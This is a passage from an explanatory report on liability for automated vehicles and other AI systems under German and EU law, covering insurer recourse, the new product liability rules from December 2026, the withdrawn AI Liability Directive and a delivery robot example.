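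If a driverless shuttle hits a motorcycle, these data can show that the supervisor approved the manoeuvre, that the connection was slow and that the shuttle was running a particular software version. An expert can compare the accident with others involving the same version. The list does not include a full record of what the software detected and why it chose its path. The section also leaves Spindler's conflict over data protection unresolved, because it gives the data to the keeper, the authority and claimants but creates no general right for manufacturers to use them for product monitoring.

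### Will the insurer get its money back?

In 2017, the legislature left manufacturers out of the Road Traffic Act's liability rules and expected insurers to take recourse against them under product liability law. Pütz and colleagues tested that expectation by analysing the statutes and how they interact. They asked whether the system protects victims, makes the responsible party pay and keeps costs low. They did not study actual recourse claims, so their findings on insurers' behaviour are predictions. Such claims were rare because human error caused more than 90 per cent of accidents.

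They found that the system broadly protects victims, except in very large accidents. In the most expensive motor liability case on record, a driver's error led to a collision with a train, which derailed and hit another train. Ten people died, about 80 were injured and the insured loss was about 30 million euros. If an automated car had caused the accident without any fault of the driver, victims would have had to claim separately against the manufacturer for losses above the cap on the keeper's liability.

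An insurer seeking recourse against the manufacturer first faces legal obstacles. In the example, the insurer can try to use the 1989 Act to recover the 10 million euros it paid for injuries. But the Act excludes damage to commercial property, so if all 1.5 million euros of property damage was to the restaurant, the insurer must rely on tort for that part. This exclusion will affect more claims as companies replace private owners. The 500-euro threshold matters far less, since claims below it made up only 0.43 per cent of German motor liability losses in 2015.

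Insurers may also lack the engineers and data to prove a software defect. Hiring outside experts is clearly worthwhile when 11.5 million euros are at stake, but not for a dented door. A manufacturer whose software causes thousands of small collisions could therefore escape most of their cost.

Pütz and colleagues also doubt that insurers will want to sue. Keepers cannot force them to, although a keeper may lose their no-claims discount if the insurer does not recover its payment. If insurers regularly shifted losses to manufacturers, motor premiums would shrink and product liability insurers would gain the business. This seems the weaker obstacle, because a single insurer that forgoes 11.5 million euros bears the whole loss, while the benefit of a larger motor insurance market also goes to its competitors. Pütz and colleagues propose a duty on insurers to pursue recourse in their customers'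 favour, easier proof of defects and the removal of some exclusions.

Christian Armbrüster, a German insurance-law scholar, questioned in 2017 whether any of this matters much. According to Pütz and colleagues, he argued that keepers ultimately pay either way, through insurance premiums or through a higher purchase price that covers the manufacturer's liability.

That is largely true of keepers as a group, but Pütz and colleagues give three reasons why claims against the manufacturer still matter. An individual keeper can lose a no-claims discount for an accident that the software caused. A manufacturer that has included future claims in the price bears the loss if they turn out higher, whereas an insurer can raise the next year's premium. And if manufacturers pay, unreliable cars become more expensive to buy, which encourages more careful testing. Armbrüster's point somewhat weakens the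 last argument, because German insurers already grade premiums by car model. This can make unreliable cars more expensive to run, but only after enough accidents have happened.

### The new Act from 9 December 2026

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the product liability rules of 1985. In October 2026 the Bundestag passed the German Act that implements the directive, and the Act applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). This section describes the provisions of the bill for that Act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Parliament had little room to change the bill's main points, because the directive largely prohibits both stricter and looser national rules.

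| | Act of 1989 | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold separately | Disputed | A product |
| Cap on injuries from one defect | 85 million euros | None |
| Damaged property | Mainly private use | All except things used solely for work |
| First 500 euros of property damage | Owner pays | Manufacturer pays |
| Loss of private data | Not covered | Covered |

The new status of software changes little for car makers, as Spindler's argument about embedded systems would suggest, but it matters more to suppliers. If a component that the car maker included or approved makes the car defective, the car maker and the supplier are both liable. Components include digital services that the car needs to perform one of its functions. The German federal government gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. A supplier is not liable if the defect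 came from the car's design or the car maker's instructions. Developers who provide open-source software outside any business activity are exempt, but a car maker that builds it into a car is not.

The new rules also largely answer Spindler's question about updates. A manufacturer that can still update a car remains liable for defects caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety, though the rules impose no general duty to supply updates. When deciding whether a car is defective, a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it and how the car's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A car does not become defective merely because the manufacturer later releases something better.

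The development-risk defence survives in a narrower form. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in 2027 with an error that nobody can yet detect. In 2029, data from other cars reveal the error, but the manufacturer sends no update, and the car crashes in 2030. Under the 1989 Act, the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the error was undetectable in 2027, and the victim would have to rely on the manufacturer's duty in tort to monitor its products. Under the new rules, the relevant time is when the car leaves the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer keeps control as long as it can provide updates, so it could no longer rely on what nobody knew in 2027. Damage caused by an error that is still undiscoverable at the time of the crash remains uncompensated. German law makes manufacturers of genetically modified products liable even for some development risks, and the bill preserves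 that rule.

The new rules adopt part of what Spindler wanted on proof. Claimants who present a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection of trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. If proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or the causal link is probable.

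This makes the limited record under section 63a more useful. A car that steers itself off the motorway into a rest area in normal conditions looks like an obvious malfunction. An entry showing that the system was driving helps rule out the driver as the cause, even though it does not explain why the system left the motorway. The manufacturer would then have to show that the car was not defective.

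Insurers should also benefit, since the explanatory notes to the bill confirm that people who take over a victim's claim may bring it. The German government expects motor insurers to keep paying victims first and then recover the money from car makers and service providers. Easier access to evidence reduces the insurers' technical disadvantage, but the bill does not oblige them to sue. They will also still need tort law to claim for damage to a restaurant or a delivery van used solely for business.

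The new rules apply to products marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026) corrected this date from 9 December. The Level 3 cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold before withdrawing their systems therefore remain under the 1989 Act, which could apply to accidents until late 2036. The law is less clear if such a car receives a faulty update in 2027. A victim could argue that the update is software and therefore a new product under the new rules, while the manufacturer would reply that the update only changed part of an old car.

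## From cars to other AI systems

Most AI systems have a manufacturer but no keeper. According to the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures*, Austrian law makes the vehicle's owner liable when an AI-steered car causes an accident, but liability is less clear when AI misdiagnoses cancer. Gregor Christandl, a professor at Graz, is comparing how several countries deal with such cases. One option is strict liability for high-risk AI.

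Spindler made a similar distinction for Germany in his 2016 lecture. Self-driving cars and other robots both run on unpredictable software, but the law treats their victims very differently.

Suppose a cleaning robot in a railway station skids on a wet floor and knocks a traveller down. No keeper is strictly liable for the robot, so the traveller has to find someone who was careless or prove that a product was defective. The station's operator can blame the cleaning company, which can blame the manufacturer, which can blame the supplier of the sensors.

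Spindler saw no need to change the basis of liability for cars, because the keeper's strict liability, which is capped and insured, already spares most victims from having to find the cause. Where no strict liability exists, he considered reform necessary because of the problems of causation and proof. He also suggested combining supervisory law, liability law and technical standards for technology that people cannot fully control.

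Spindler did not explain in the lecture how liability, technical rules and supervision would fit together, but Germany's later rules for driverless vehicles, which combine official approval, technical requirements and keeper liability, suggest how they could. Liability alone comes too late to prevent the first accident, and it often depends on evidence that only technical rules will preserve. Supervision can keep a dangerous machine off the road, but it does not compensate people who are injured.

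### The 2007 report

Spindler had worked on these problems long before the lecture. On the slide about the mix of rules, he cited his 2007 report for the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) on the responsibilities of IT manufacturers, users and intermediaries.

He was still citing it in his chapter on the European Commission's AI proposals in Spindler and Muriel Ciceri (2023), *Challenges of Law and Technology*. He used it to support the point that the burden of proof is a considerable obstacle for people harmed by IT products, and an even greater one for people harmed by AI systems.

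He also cited it when discussing programs from different makers that run together. Because software changes so quickly and people can combine it in so many ways, he wanted to hold a manufacturer responsible for such combinations only if it provides an interface for the other program, or if that program is so common that the manufacturer must expect people to use it. This suggests an answer to a question he left open in the lecture, whether a car maker must monitor accessories. A car maker that lets drivers connect their phones to the dashboard would have to watch for apps that disturb the system, but probably not for a device that a hobbyist has soldered to the wiring.

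Cars mainly harm people and property, which tort law clearly protects. Other faulty IT systems may instead destroy data, and German lawyers have long disagreed about whether section 823 of the Civil Code protects data as such. Spindler thought the Commission's product liability proposal, which compensated consumers for lost data, would settle the dispute in favour of protection. He saw no good reason to limit that protection to consumers.

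### Strict liability for operators

Spindler returned to robots in his 2019 chapter, *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things and for Robots*. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), who edited *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, cite it on questions including the choice between one rule for all AI and rules for each sector, the role of insurance, and the unpredictability of self-learning systems.

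In their introduction, the editors argue that product liability is not enough, because many risks depend on how and how much somebody uses an AI system, and a victim can hardly trace them to a defect. A system that keeps learning may also behave in ways its operator could not foresee. The editors doubt that this should excuse the operator, who keeps the system running and benefits from it.

The editors find it harder to say what form the liability should take. A general rule could cover new inventions immediately, but it might make people strictly liable for every use of AI in a smartphone. Rules for particular sectors are more predictable but always lag behind the technology. The editors favour sector rules that combine existing kinds of liability.

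In its 2019 report, the EU's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also recommended strict liability for operators of technology that exposes others to an increased risk of harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. If two companies could count as the operator, such as a shop that uses a robot and a software company that constantly updates and supports it, the one with more control over the risk would be liable.

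The group also wanted devices to keep logs where appropriate. If the company responsible failed to log data or give victims reasonable access to it, the burden of proof would shift to that company. Both ideas resemble proposals Spindler made in 2016, but his membership in the group does not show that he supported all its recommendations.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. The first became the new product liability rules. The second, the AI Liability Directive, dealt only with fault liability and mainly concerned companies that use AI systems, since the first already made manufacturers strictly liable.

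For example, a woman who believed that a company's recruitment software had rejected her because of her sex would first have asked the company for information about the software. If it refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, provided that her claim was plausible and the software was a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. If the company ignored the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duties. The court could then also have presumed that the breach had influenced the software's decision, if this seemed likely and she had shown that the decision caused her loss. The company could have tried to rebut both presumptions.

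Spindler thought the proposal fell far short of the strict liability that the European Parliament and the expert group had called for. The applicant would still have to find out that a high-risk AI system was involved. The directive would not help her if a recruiter had made the final decision based on the software's recommendation. The Commission argued that victims can always establish causation when a human makes the decision. Spindler did not see why a human decision should be so different from one made by the software alone, and he doubted that the exception was compatible with the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company could presumably have avoided the directive by having an employee review the software's recommendations before rejecting anyone.

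The Commission had avoided strict liability in this proposal so as not to slow innovation. Spindler found this odd because innovation comes mainly from manufacturers and their suppliers, and the Commission had made them strictly liable in the other proposal. He questioned why it expected innovation from companies that merely use AI.

In the abstract of *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2023), Spindler describes the product liability proposal as seemingly revolutionary because it treats software as a product. He writes that the AI proposal mainly helps claimants with causation and otherwise relies on national law. He argues for "a stricter liability model" but does not specify in the abstract who should be liable under it.

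He had reservations about unlimited liability. In the longer chapter he called it more than remarkable that the Commission wanted no cap on product liability, partly because it was unclear whether companies could insure against such a risk. In his lecture he likewise counted the liability caps among the advantages of the rules for cars.

The AI Liability Directive would have changed little for road accidents. Spindler noted that it set only minimum standards, so Germany could have kept strict liability for vehicle keepers. He thought it could have affected claims against the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle, who is liable only for fault. If a supervisor carelessly approved a manoeuvre and the vehicle hit a motorcyclist, the court might have presumed that the carelessness led to the manoeuvre. The motorcyclist would still have had to prove the carelessness.

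The directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Where operators are not strictly liable, people harmed by AI therefore have to rely mainly on product liability and national rules on fault.

The AI Act may help some victims. Spindler expected it to affect German liability law through section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which gives people a claim when someone violates a statute meant to protect them. But most victims will have to wait, because an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

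### Wagner's case for the manufacturer

Gerhard Wagner argues that liability should follow control for other AI systems too, and opposes shifting it to their users and operators. Users do not write the software and usually cannot change it, so holding them liable does little to improve it. A manufacturer can correct an error in every copy at once. Wagner therefore welcomed the Commission's 2022 decision to focus on manufacturers.

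Manufacturers' liability normally depends on a defect, however, and it is difficult to say when an algorithm is defective. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), Wagner considers comparing it with other algorithms. If three manufacturers' robots cause one, two and three accidents per million journeys, and the best robot sets the standard, the other two are defective. Their manufacturers must pay for all their accidents, including those the best robot would also have caused, while the best robot's manufacturer pays nothing. Wagner doubts that fair competition could survive such a rule. Strict liability would avoid the problem, because each manufacturer would pay for the accidents its own robots cause.

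Wagner also criticised the European Parliament's 2020 proposal, which would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and users of other AI systems liable for fault. Operators included "backend operators", companies that provide data and continuing support for a system. Wagner (2021) argues in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that this category creates needless friction with product liability. Friction can arise because the company that supports a system is often the one that made it. He adds that the proposal would interfere with strict liability under national law and force some countries to give up rules more generous to victims.

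The last two objections are strong for cars in Germany, where keeper liability already works, but much weaker for machines that national law does not cover with a similar rule.

### A delivery robot on the pavement

A restaurant uses a delivery robot that travels along the pavement at up to 6 kilometres per hour. A pedestrian falls over it and breaks a hip. The robot is probably a motor vehicle under the Road Traffic Act's broad definition, but section 8 probably still exempts it from strict liability as a slow vehicle, because a simple pavement robot lacks the equipment the Act requires for an autonomous driving function. At that speed it generally does not need motor insurance either.

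The pedestrian's chances depend on what happened and on whom the law makes liable:

| Cause of the fall | Restaurant liable for fault | Operator strictly liable | Manufacturer liable for defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot had stopped correctly and the pedestrian did not see it | Claim probably fails | Claim succeeds, but carelessness may reduce it | Claim probably fails |
| The software did not recognise the pedestrian | Claim probably fails | Claim succeeds | Claim succeeds if the court finds a defect |
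| The restaurant ignored a warning about worn brakes | Claim succeeds if the pedestrian can prove it | Claim succeeds | Claim probably fails |

The first case supports the editors' argument that some risks come from using a machine rather than from a defect. The restaurant decides whether to send the robot past a school just as lessons end, and strict liability gives it a reason to choose another time. A strictly liable manufacturer could also influence the route, for example by blocking certain streets or charging more for busy ones, but it would know less about the neighbourhood than the restaurant. Wagner's argument is stronger in the second case, because the restaurant can do nothing about the software.

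Many restaurants would rent such a robot from a company that also develops and monitors it. Under the expert group's test, that company would probably be the liable operator because it has more control over the risk. Wagner would also hold that company liable, but as the manufacturer. The two approaches lead to different defendants mainly when the restaurant buys the robot and runs it itself.

Insurance also favours the larger company. A company with 500 robots can spread the cost of accidents across its fleet and learn from each accident, while a restaurant with a single robot can only buy a policy. Insurers know much less about pavement robots than about cars, and pooling accident data, which Spindler valued, takes time. But a light robot at walking pace can do far less damage than a car, so even a modest compulsory policy with a cap would cover most accidents.

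The pedestrian's greatest difficulty is proof, because the restaurant or the rental company holds whatever data exist, and the recording duties for automated and autonomous vehicles probably do not apply. Under the new Product Liability Act, the pedestrian can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The withdrawn directive would have allowed a similar request in claims against the restaurant, but only if the robot counted as high-risk AI.

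The pedestrian may not know whose robot it was. A registration plate and compulsory insurance would solve that problem whether the law made the restaurant or the manufacturer strictly liable. The insurer could pay for the broken hip before any dispute about the software was settled.
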